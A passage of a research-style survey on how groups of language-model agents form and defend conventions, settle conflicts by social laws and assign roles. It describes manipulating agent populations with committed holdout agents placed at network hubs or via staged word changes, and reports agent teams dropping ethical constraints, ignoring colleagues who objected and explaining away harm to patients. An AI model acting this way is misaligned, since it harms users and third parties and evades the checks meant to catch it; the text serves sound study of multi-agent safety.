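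The usual benchmark for critical mass in human groups is about 25%, from an experiment that Centola, Becker and colleagues published in 2018. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes how 194 participants played a repeated naming game online in 10 groups, and a model calibrated to that set-up also gave a critical mass of about 25%. Claude's groups needed one agent fewer than 25% of the group. The other three models' groups were well above or below that figure, so it is not a safe default for language-model agents.

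Theory doesn't give a universal figure either. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) puts it at about 10% for the classical naming game and about 7% if only the hearer updates its list. In one simulation from *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), where agents interact in groups and communicate imperfectly, a single committed agent overturned the convention in a population of 327.

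### Steady when undisturbed, weak under pressure

Of the two models' conventions, the one that was steadier in undisturbed groups was easier to overturn. Without opposition, Llama 3 groups that started in agreement on M stayed there, while Llama 3.1 groups on M fluctuated a little. But 13% of agents could overturn the Llama 3 convention, compared with 42% for Llama 3.1.

To explain the difference, Ashery and colleagues examined the agents' memories, this time using 24 agents and a memory of five for both models. Llama 3.1 agents had more varied memories, but they tended to respond to those memories by returning to M. When a Llama 3 group included one committed agent, some of the others briefly remembered only successful encounters on Q, which left them no reason to return to M. A long period of perfect agreement may therefore show only that the convention has not yet been tested.

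### Where the holdouts sit in the network

In those groups any two agents could meet, so every position was equivalent. Passaro, Flint and colleagues removed this assumption in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (October 2026). They simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents with the same 11 word pairs, using the policies that Flint and colleagues had extracted from older GPT, Phi, Llama and Qwen models.

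The comparison covers four networks. In a well-mixed group, any agent can meet any other. In a regular network, each agent has exactly four neighbours. In a nearly equal network, most agents have four or five. In an unequal network of 10,000 agents, each has between four and 100 neighbours. The best-connected agents are called hubs.

For the tests with committed agents, the researchers used 10,000 agents and defined the critical mass as the smallest share of committed agents that flipped the group in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives medians over all models, word pairs and directions of change. The last column, which is not in the paper, estimates the committed agents' share of all link ends from the formula that generated each network.

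| Network | Position of committed agents | Median critical mass | Share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | best connected | 2.6% | about 16% |
| Unequal | random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Unequal | least connected | 34.9% | about 17% |
| Nearly equal | best connected | 6.4% | about 13% |
| Nearly equal | random | 12.8% | 13% |
| Nearly equal | least connected | 15.4% | about 13% |

Measured by headcount, hubs are far more effective than other agents. Measured by links, the three positions need almost the same share. What matters, at least for the typical case, seems to be how often ordinary agents meet a holdout. The paper's formula for the number of encounters points the same way. After t population rounds, an agent with k links has had an average of

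n = 2kt/⟨k⟩

encounters, where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links. On the unequal network, ten rounds give an agent with four links about nine encounters and a hub with 55 links about 127.

Capping the number of agents that an outsider can add is therefore weak protection if one of them can become a hub. Limiting each newcomer's share of encounters addresses the problem more directly. An attacker at a hub only has to keep using an ordinary word, so it does not need to break into any other agent or send a malicious instruction.

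Networks of agents with hubs already exist. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that engagement on Moltbook, a social media platform for AI agents, was very unequal, with a few hubs that could carry misinformation to the whole population. The agents there were not playing a naming game, so the 2.6% figure can't be applied to them.

The medians also don't show the extreme cases. For the best-connected positions on the unequal network, the mean critical mass was 9.0%, more than three times the median. In Qwen groups with committed agents at random positions, overturning one word of the pair {gay, straight} took 99.2% of agents and overturning the other took 1.3%. In seven tests with committed agents at the least connected positions, the convention changed only when every agent was committed.

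### When a well-mixed test overstates robustness

The network changed the critical mass even when committed agents were placed at random. "Preferred" means the word that a well-mixed group usually settles on.

| Model | Convention under attack | Four neighbours each | Unequal | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | preferred | 12.2% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | other | 5.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
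| Phi-4 | preferred | 12.8% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | other | 10.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | preferred | 42.2% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | other | 7.0% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | preferred | 30.7% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | other | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A designer who tested a well-mixed Phi group would conclude that its preferred word could survive a quarter of the agents refusing to use it. If each agent interacted with four neighbours instead, an eighth of the agents would be enough to overturn it.

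Repeated meetings probably explain much of this. In a large well-mixed group with 12.8% committed agents, everyone meets them at the same average rate. If each agent has four fixed neighbours, about 8% of agents will by chance have at least two committed ones. Those agents keep encountering the new word in at least half of their meetings. Once they switch, their own neighbours encounter it more often too, so it can spread further.

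Llama doesn't fit this account, because its preferred words were hardest to overturn on the regular network and easiest in the well-mixed group, the reverse of GPT and Phi. Its other words were so easy to overturn that the network made no significant difference. In six of the nine pairs that could be tested, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough. For Qwen's preferred words, the critical mass varied between networks but followed no clear order. Changing who meets whom can be done with any model, but its effect on robustness can reverse from one model to another.

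The refusing agents' position in the network had a more consistent effect than the network's overall shape. In any condition on either network where agents had different numbers of links, placing the refusing agents at hubs never required a larger share of them than placing them at random, and random placement never required a larger share than placing them at the least connected positions.

### Speed, winners and the chance of agreeing at all

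Well-mixed groups of GPT, Phi and Qwen agents reached consensus fastest, and groups with four neighbours per agent were slowest. Qwen groups with four neighbours per agent took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as well-mixed ones, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours, no word pair took more than 1.8 times as long, so a modest number of links recovers most of the speed. Llama again differed, and for three of its word pairs the order was fully reversed, with four-neighbour groups fastest and well-mixed groups slowest.

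Hubs settled somewhat earlier than other agents, but only because they had far more encounters. By the time each reached the same success rate, a typical hub had taken part in about 8.4 times as many encounters as a poorly connected agent.

The network usually had no influence on which word won. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, 40 had the same usual winner on every network. Both exceptions were GPT pairs:

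- In well-mixed groups of 1,000, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs, and in larger groups it always won. With four neighbours each, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000.
- "Tall" won at least 99.5% of well-mixed runs, while "short" won at least 94.5% of runs on the regular network.

Both reversals became stronger as groups grew, so they were not due to chance. On the regular network, every agent has the same number of encounters on average, and the only difference from a well-mixed group is that agents keep meeting the same partners. These repeated meetings must change the winner, though Passaro and colleagues don't trace how.

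Fixed neighbours also allowed agreement in a group that could not otherwise reach it. Large well-mixed Llama groups never settled on "young" or "old". With four neighbours each, they reached consensus in every run, after a median of 64 to 79 rounds. They did so on the nearly equal network too, but almost never on the unequal one. Consensus disappeared again when the researchers reshuffled all the links before every encounter but kept each agent's number of links the same. Local agreement between persistent neighbours was therefore necessary, but it was not sufficient for every word pair. With {more, less}, groups failed to agree on every network, except in a tenth of the runs with 1,000 agents on the regular one.

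### Conventions that collapse without opponents

In 15 conditions, the measured critical mass was zero. The group started in full agreement and moved to the other word without any committed agents. This result is less widespread than the number 15 suggests, because all the cases are Llama groups that started on either "her" or "short", retested on different networks and with different planned positions for the committed agents.

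A critical mass of zero means the group had no stable convention to overturn. Llama agents sometimes produce the other word even when all their recent encounters succeeded, and their responses to the resulting mismatches move the group further from the convention. Llama 3.1 groups in Ashery and colleagues' experiment abandoned the convention Q in the same way.

The word "her" held as a convention in well-mixed groups but collapsed on all three sparser networks. Flint and colleagues calculated that small deviations from it die out in a large well-mixed Llama group, and a well-mixed group in the later simulations did not abandon it unaided. A plausible cause of the collapse is that two neighbours that both deviate can reinforce each other when they meet again, whereas in a large well-mixed group they would probably never meet again. The simulations did not isolate this cause.

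Designers should therefore run a settled group on the network they intend to use before adding any opponents. Otherwise, if the convention was already failing, they could wrongly conclude that a tiny minority had defeated it.

### More than two options

All the thresholds so far come from games with two options. With a third, an attacker might move the group in stages. Suppose that changing "done" directly to "closed" takes 20% of agents, but changing "done" to "finished" takes 5% and changing "finished" to "closed" takes 8%. An attacker whose agents can change their word between stages would need only 8%.

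Flint and colleagues examine this kind of attack in *Indirect tipping* (2026). Passaro and colleagues note more generally that larger sets of options open indirect routes between conventions, which change how difficult an attack is. A critical mass measured for one pair of words is therefore not a safe limit when agents can also use other words. A schema that restricts a field to two values would remove the indirect routes but not the direct one.

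### Conventions formed under a schema

None of these studies tested whether a schema makes a convention harder to overturn. Zhang and Woisetschläger planted no committed agents in their tagged groups, Ashery and colleagues used the same reply format throughout, and Passaro and colleagues' simulated agents exchanged only a word.

A schema alone does not exclude a holdout. In a group that has settled on C7, an agent that always sends `@say {name: C3}` still follows the format, so only a rule that rejects C3 would stop it. Clear messages might help the majority reinforce its name, but they would make the holdout's name just as easy to read and remember.

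The test would also have to switch off SIGN's copying rule. If that rule alone determined the names, with one pair meeting per round and α = 0.5, a single committed agent would convert the other eleven in 242 rounds on average. The only state the group could never leave would be agreement with that agent. A collapse of the convention in that game would be due to the copying rule, not to the schema or the model.

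A fair comparison would bring tagged and free-text groups to the same level of agreement on the same name, then add one, two or more committed agents to each. It would also need to count unreadable replies in both groups, because a committed agent whose replies can't be read puts no pressure on the others, which could make free-text groups look more robust than they are.

### Agents that reason or recognise an opponent

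The agents in these tests had little chance to notice that anyone was working against them. Their memories didn't record which partner they had met, so they couldn't tell one stubborn agent met five times from five agents that had each changed their minds. They also couldn't reason before choosing a word.

An agent that knew who had sent each message could recognise a holdout and ignore it, report it or ask why it disagreed, which could raise the critical mass considerably. The agent could also refuse to meet the holdout, although Saab and Abdallah's results suggest that pairing only similar agents can split a group. But reasoning could also make an attack easier, because a committed agent could argue that its word was clearer, claim that the standard had changed or pretend to speak for the operator.

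Switching words also has no downside for an agent in these games once its partners have switched. Agents that share a database, by contrast, have to convert stored records, so they may reject a new label even when most of their partners use it. Agents with a rule about safety or payment may be instructed to follow it no matter how many partners abandon it. The critical masses measured so far are for agents that choose between equally good words based only on their recent encounters.

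## Fixing in advance who goes first

When two agents try to edit the same file, one has to wait. A designer can settle the order before they start with a rule such as "the agent with the lower number goes first". If every agent follows the rule, it always produces a decision, and the agents don't need to exchange messages or remember past encounters. But the decision can be poor if the rule ignores how much each agent would lose by waiting.

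### Social laws

A rule of this kind is a social law, which restricts what agents may do while leaving each able to reach its goals. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) proposed such laws as a compromise between two ways of running many robots in one building. In the first, one programmer writes the behaviour of every robot and has to revise it whenever a robot joins or leaves. In the second, each programmer works alone, and the robots negotiate or appeal to a central controller, perhaps at every step. Under a social law that every robot keeps to the right of the path, head-on collisions don't happen, and each programmer can still choose a robot's route.

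They call a law useful if an agent can get from any state in a chosen set, such as all locations, to any other state in that set by a permitted plan that works whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent with fewer plans.

Their example is a group of robots on a grid with n rows and n columns. One law makes every robot move continuously around a single loop through all the cells. The robots never collide and need no sensors, but on a 100 × 100 grid a robot that wants to reach the cell just behind it has to travel 9,999 steps. A more flexible law creates a network of one-way streets and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first. It requires robots to detect others one cell away. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a robot can complete a journey that would take it t steps alone in about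 t + 2n steps, so on the 100 × 100 grid a 100-step journey takes about 300 steps.

### Flexible laws, simple laws and the difficulty of finding either

A system often has several useful laws. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) suggests two ways to choose between them. A minimal law is a useful law from which the designer can't remove any restriction without making it useless. A simple law requires agents to distinguish between only a few situations, so agents with poor sensors can follow it. A ban on overtaking at night is simpler than a rule that allows overtaking when no car is coming, because drivers can follow the ban without checking for oncoming cars.

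The two aims can conflict. Suppose vehicles move between 12 stations on a ring. The law "always move clockwise" prevents collisions and requires no sensors, but a vehicle at station 5 needs 11 moves to reach station 4. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's minimal law has two restrictions:

- A vehicle may not stay still if another vehicle is directly behind it.
- A vehicle may move backwards only if the two stations behind it are empty.

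The vehicle at station 5 can now reach station 4 in one move if stations 3 and 4 are empty, but it has to be able to see them.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one in polynomial time for every system. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a route, in which each clause, such as "x or y or not z", becomes a step that the agent has to pass. The action "x" gets the agent past that step only if the law bans "not x". A law that lets the agent pass every step therefore also solves the puzzle.

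Improving a law can be hard too. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz showed that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as an NP-complete problem) to decide whether a useful law would remain useful without one of its bans. They also showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether there is a useful law of the simplest kind, which permits an agent the same actions in every situation.

These results concern the worst case, and a designer has to find the law only once, before the agents start. The search is also manageable in some special cases, such as when an agent's state consists of a few separate parts and each part depends on only a few laws. A designer can write the law by hand for something as small as the order of access to a file. For language-model agents, the bigger problem is that the theory assumes they will obey the law.

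### Telling language models which fork to take

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested rules of order on a classic computer science problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat, a situation called a deadlock.

One remedy is to tell even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. Deadlock requires every agent to hold the fork on the same side, which can't happen if they all follow this rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents deadlocked in 90% of 30 runs with an ordinary prompt, but in none of 20 runs when the prompt included the rule. Three rounds of discussion before each move also brought the rate to zero, but the rule needed no messages. The main comparison of prompts used only this model, so it doesn't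 show that others would follow the rule as reliably.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari compared five models under another rule, in which the agents take turns in a fixed order. They counted a run as a deadlock if the agents got stuck or ran out of time.

| Agents | Deadlock when acting at once | Deadlock when taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
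| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 30 runs, so small differences mean little. Taking turns solved the problem for three of the models but not for Claude Opus 4.5, whose agents often used their turn to wait until time ran out. A designer can fix the order of moves for any model, but the effect clearly varies by model, because an agent given the first move may not use it.

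Taking turns also reduced the number of meals per time step by 61% to 83%, depending on the model. Some of this drop may come from how the researchers counted time, since in one place they describe a single agent acting per step.

### Robots that want the same goal

The fork rule has little downside because it hardly matters which fork an agent takes first. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, studied conflicts where the choice does matter. They placed two to six simulated robots on a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles and as many goals as robots. The team finished when its last robot arrived. A language model ranked the goals for each robot, and the robots exchanged these rankings once.

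When robots competed for the same goal or cell, the researchers settled the conflict in one of two ways. Under the fixed rule, the lowest-numbered robot won. In the other method, each robot's copy of the model nominated a winner without seeing the other nominations. All the copies received the same description of the conflict, including the costs, and were told in the prompt that the others were identical models.

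In the paper's example, robots R1 and R2 both want goal G, and the loser has to go to goal H.

| Robot | Steps to G | Steps to H |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3 | 5 |
| R2 | 4 | 8 |

The rule gives G to R1 because R1 has the lower number. R2 then needs 8 steps to reach H, so the team finishes in 8. If R2 takes G instead, it arrives in 4 steps and R1 reaches H in 5, so the team finishes in 5.

Both agreements are Nash equilibria. The researchers counted a clash over G as 10 steps and a case where neither robot took G as 11, so neither robot gains by changing its nomination alone. Their quality measure is 1 for the best agreement and 0 for the worst equilibrium, in which the robots nominate at random and the expected result is equivalent to 8.75 steps. The lowest-number rule guarantees agreement here, but on R1, which scores only 0.20.

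The full experiment had 3,500 trials with seven open-weight models, and the nominating agents faced 8,511 conflicts. If their nominations differed, the robots waited one step and tried again with the candidates listed in reverse order. If they still disagreed, they waited again, and the program then chose a winner at random.

| Model | Agreed at the first attempt | Needed a random choice | Average steps, fixed rule | Average steps, nominations |
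|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 0.3% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 0.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 0.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 0.6% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 9.3% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 16.3% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

Average completion time improved for all seven models, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps. The best possible assignment of goals would have averaged 13.17 steps. The averages leave out trials that had not finished after 100 steps, but nominations also reduced their number from 37 to 9. Not every trial got faster, and Llama 3.2 3B achieved the best possible time in fewer trials with nominations (135) than with the rule (145).

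The gains reflect the whole procedure, including the retry and the random choice. This matters most for Llama 3.1 8B, whose agents agreed at the first attempt in 60.6% of conflicts, not much more than the 50% expected if they had nominated at random. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test random choice alone, so it is unclear how much of the two Llama models' improvement came from the models' own judgement.

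The copies were likely to give identical answers, because they ran at a temperature of 0 and their prompts differed only in which robot was answering. The study did not pair different models, so its results don't apply to robots from different makers.

The comparison also puts fixed rules at a disadvantage, because the rule tested ignored the cost of each possible agreement, which the program had already calculated to write the prompts. The program could have chosen the agreement with the lowest cost itself, using the lowest number only to break ties. That rule would have settled every conflict immediately, without calling a language model. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test it, so their results show the value of taking costs into account but not of asking a model to do so.

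Settling conflicts well didn't make up for a poor choice of goals. Qwen2.5-VL agents agreed almost as often as the Gemma agents, but they had more than twice as many conflicts and took longer to finish. Even with nominations, both Llama models were slower than a simple program that assigned goals by distance and took 16.11 steps on average.

### When no choice is better than another

The robots' costs usually determined one winner. Without such a difference, even copies of the same model can fail to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to coordinate with no prior agreement. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light as a free signal or spend 5 points to remove the wall.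 Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

The light could mean "cat" or "dog", and both codes work equally well. If the players are equally likely to use the same code or opposite ones, signalling earns 0 points on average, while removing the wall always earns 5. Yet many agents signalled and treated their own code as the natural one. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", after noting that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. GPT-5.2 decided that the natural meaning was "dog".

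Hayler and colleagues then told agents that their partner was an identical copy. This made coordination worse, although it should have helped if each model had a consistent idea of the natural code. As Alice, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%. Otherwise it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

Newer models did not reliably avoid the mistake. At the highest of three levels of reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time, Grok 4.5 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11%. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at the lowest level.

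The same study includes direct tests of who goes first. In one, two agents have to swap places through a tunnel with a section wide enough for only one. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast always managed it, and copies of GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of games, though they took about nine turns on average when five were enough. Agents that wrote a program in advance did worse. Claude Opus 4.5's programs worked when one program controlled both players, but two of three pairings failed when the players used programs the model had written on separate occasions.

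As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues gave every agent a written principle against relying on arbitrary conventions, including roles that the players could swap. In the animal game, all the pairs of models they tested then took the safe 5 points. But on a bridge that collapses if both players stay on it too long, Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, because each agent waited for the other to step on first. One player has to go first, and nothing in the game determines which. A social law such as "player 1 crosses first" would supply the arbitrary choice that the principle forbids. It would work because both players would know it in advance, so neither would have to guess.

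### A fixed order with a free choice of role

On open-ended work, a fixed order can also determine what each agent knows when it acts. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of organising teams of agents on invented business tasks, such as planning a security migration. It covers eight models and, according to its abstract, 25,000 tasks, although its table of experiments adds up to 20,810. The scores below range from 0.25 to 1.

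| Organisation | How agents get their roles | 8 GPT-4.1-mini agents | 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | One agent assigns roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Fixed order | Each agent sees the finished work of those before it, then picks a role or sits out | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Announced intentions | All agents announce a role, then make a final choice | 0.510 | not reported |
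| Full autonomy | All agents choose at once, seeing only roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | not reported |

Fixed order beat full autonomy by 44% in the pilot with GPT-4.1-mini. In the later test, it beat central control by 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and 12% with GLM-5. These similar gains across three models are better evidence of a model-agnostic effect than most of the knobs in this reference have.

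A language model (GPT-4o in the earlier experiments and GPT-5.4 in the later ones) rated each answer from 1 to 4 on each of accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the score is the total divided by 16. The 14% gain is therefore 1.7 points out of 16, and the 44% gain is 3.5. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may favour long answers and that the tasks were synthetic. An agent that builds on earlier work could easily produce a fuller answer that is no more useful.

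The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the order, because agents later in the sequence had more information. Dochkina attributes the advantage to their seeing finished work instead of plans or old records. Measuring the effect of order alone would require a test in which agents take turns but can't see earlier results. The arrangement is also slow, since sixteen agents have to work one after another, while under central control fifteen of them can work at the same time.

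Dochkina also concludes that weaker models do better under rigid structure. That conclusion rests mainly on a separate test with eight agents, in which letting agents choose their own roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. However, GLM-5 gained 12% when a fixed order with free roles replaced central control, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, did best under that same arrangement. The evidence suggests that some models choose roles badly when nothing else guides them, but it doesn't establish a general threshold below which agents need assigned roles.

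### Rules that ignore costs and rules that use them

A law can meet its specification without serving its purpose. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz describe a group of programs that must agree on 0 or 1 by a deadline. The value should come from whichever programs send a message first, since the result presumably matters most to them. One law appoints a "general" that announces a value in the first round, and the others must adopt it. The programs always agree, and the value comes from the first sender, but only because no other program may send a message. A better law lets any program announce a value, requires all of them to adopt the majority value among the earliest announcements, and has the general announce one only if no other program has.

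The same approach works for deciding who goes first. The designer ranks by whatever matters and uses an arbitrary order only to break ties. At Shoham and Tennenholtz's junctions, for example, the robot that arrived first has priority, and a fixed preference for robots moving along columns applies only if two arrive together. The criterion has to suit the task, though, and order of arrival worked badly for the repair firm with the two "high" priority jobs.

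If the options are equal, an arbitrary rule loses nothing and saves the time agents would spend trying to agree. In Sinishaw and colleagues' trials, the retry and the random choice each added one step of waiting. The rates in their table imply an average wait of about 0.56 steps per conflict for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.01 for Gemma 4 12B. A rule that ignores costs is better when its decisions lose less than this wait on average. This is more likely when the model often fails to reach agreement or the costs are nearly equal.

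Rules that rank agents by their circumstances need measures that agents can't easily misstate, such as a robot's distance to a goal. An agent from another company can exaggerate its urgency but not a number that somebody else assigned to it, which is a good reason to use assigned numbers between competitors, even though the rule is cruder. Competitors may still refuse to follow the rule, since obeying some laws may be irrational when agents have different designers (Tennenholtz, 1998). If the lowest number goes first, a company whose agent always has the highest number would lose every conflict, so it would have little reason to comply unless the order rotated or somebody enforced the rule.

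## Assigning roles and written rules in working teams

A rule of order can settle which agent edits a file first, but it doesn't assign any agent to check that the finished program does what it should. Designers usually assign such jobs in the prompt, through roles and written rules, which work with any model that can follow instructions. In recent experiments, a role that combined a duty with the power to act often prevented harm, while rules that only forbade something were much less reliable.

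### A game that rewards different guesses

The simplest role is an identity with no duties. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested this on groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden number. Agents see only their own past guesses and whether the group's total was too high or too low. They don't know how many others are playing.

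Suppose the hidden number is 137. If all ten agents guess 13, the total is 130, and if they all guess 14, it is 140. Agents that search the same way will swing back and forth between the two. One way to win is for three agents to guess 13 and seven to guess 14, but no agent can see the others' guesses.

Riedl compared three prompts:

- The plain prompt explains the game and recommends guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
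- The persona prompt adds a short fictional biography, different for each agent.
- The theory-of-mind prompt adds a persona and an instruction to consider what the others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them.

### Telling complementary guesses from identical ones

Ten agents that all guess higher after "too low" are moving together, which doesn't help them win. To separate this from useful coordination, Riedl used mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two agents,

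I(X₁, X₂; T) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S.

X₁ and X₂ are the two agents' current guesses, each recorded as high or low, and T is both agents' guesses in the next round. U₁ is the information about T that only X₁ provides, and U₂ is the information that only X₂ provides. The redundancy, R, is the information that either guess provides on its own. The synergy, S, is the information that the two guesses provide only when seen together.

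For example, suppose both agents guess high next time if their current guesses differ, and low if they match. One current guess alone doesn't help predict the next ones, but the two together determine them, so the synergy is one bit. If the agents always make the same guess and then repeat it, either guess is enough to predict the next ones, so the redundancy is one bit and the synergy is zero.

Synergy can still be useless for the task, so Riedl also measured how well the guesses of three agents predict the whole group's error in the next round. Riedl's baseline for both measures is shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round removes stable roles but leaves the group's total unchanged. Shuffling blocks of rounds breaks the links across time.

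In tests with 200 groups per prompt, three agents' guesses predicted the group's error better than in shuffled data only under the theory-of-mind prompt. This prompt also produced the most groups with lasting differences between agents; for example, some tended to guess higher than others. Riedl concludes that the instruction produced complementary roles directed at the shared goal.

The synergy results support this less clearly. Synergy was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and only 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt. In a stricter test, which subtracts the behaviour of agents that search independently, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy. Riedl attributes their failure on another version of the test to sparse data. Win rates for GPT-4.1 groups did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

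Riedl then repeated the experiment on four other models. The table shows how often groups found the number.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

On the three larger models, the theory-of-mind prompt increased the share of groups with lasting differences between agents from 64–89% to 86–97%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 86% to 80%. But most of the improvement in winning came from the personas, and adding the instruction about other agents helped only Llama 3.1 70B, by two points. In a separate analysis, Riedl found no sign that a group's particular mix of personas mattered.

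Qwen3 agents got stuck in long loops of reasoning about what the others might be doing, so Riedl added a rule to their prompts telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. This kept the game going, but it meant that Qwen3 groups played with different prompts from the rest.

### Teams that lose sight of the overall goal

Every part of a team's product can work as intended while the product as a whole does harm. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of Claude Opus 4.1 agents that built a news recommender. One agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be misinformation at the top. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent given the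 same task.

Across 12 tasks, Opus 4.1 teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Agents with narrow subtasks tended to drop any constraint that the subtask didn't mention. Some agents ignored, and then stopped emailing, colleagues who raised ethical objections. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested remedies on five Claude models. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

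No program can do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, and the budget covers treatment for only 14, so a program that stays within it can catch at most half the cases. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program catches.

The most successful remedies were a safety lead and a safety document. The lead is one of the coders, who is responsible for the safety of the whole system and may change any file. The document is a safety specification that the manager writes before dividing up the work and shares with every coder. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to an ordinary team's safety score. Each arrangement was run about 30 times per model.

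| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +78.9 | +53.5 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +23.1 | +15.8 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +37.6 | +7.3 | +36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +15.9 | +5.3 | +19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | −0.6 | +10.5 | +10.9 |

Compared with the "single agent" column, the ordinary team lost a great deal of safety on three models and very little on the other two. A safety lead helped on every model except Opus 4.1, and the lead and document together helped on all five. Group chat helped a lot on Mythos Preview but not at all on Opus 4.6.

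Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling every coder to take responsibility for safety, or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

These gains reflect real changes in the programs' behavior, since the researchers ran each program on patients the agents had not seen. But they don't show that the programs got better at diagnosis, because a program that treats everyone scores 100% on safety and costs $4,000 per patient. On Mythos Preview, teams with a safety lead scored 19 points higher than an ordinary single agent, but the lead may only have made the team more cautious.

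On the news recommender, the lead was much less effective. Averaged over the five models, a single agent's safety score was 12.4 points higher than an ordinary team's. Adding both the lead and the document raised the team's score by 8.5 points, the document alone raised it by 5.3, and the lead alone raised it by 1.5, which could be due to chance. Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and used a language model to score the proposals. On Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

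### Why one responsible agent may do more than a group chat

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Psychologists have studied this in bystanders at emergencies. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) connects it to social loafing, people's tendency to put in less effort as their team grows.

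In the sepsis task, a dangerous error shows up only when an agent runs the finished program on patient records, and no coder's subtask includes running it. An agent can report the error in the group chat, but every agent that reads the message can assume that another will fix it. A safety lead has the duty to look for the error and the authority to fix it.

If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink among runs in which agents checked and repaired equally often. Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. When agents in a team noticed harm, they were more likely than single agents to pass the problem on, explain it away or ignore it.

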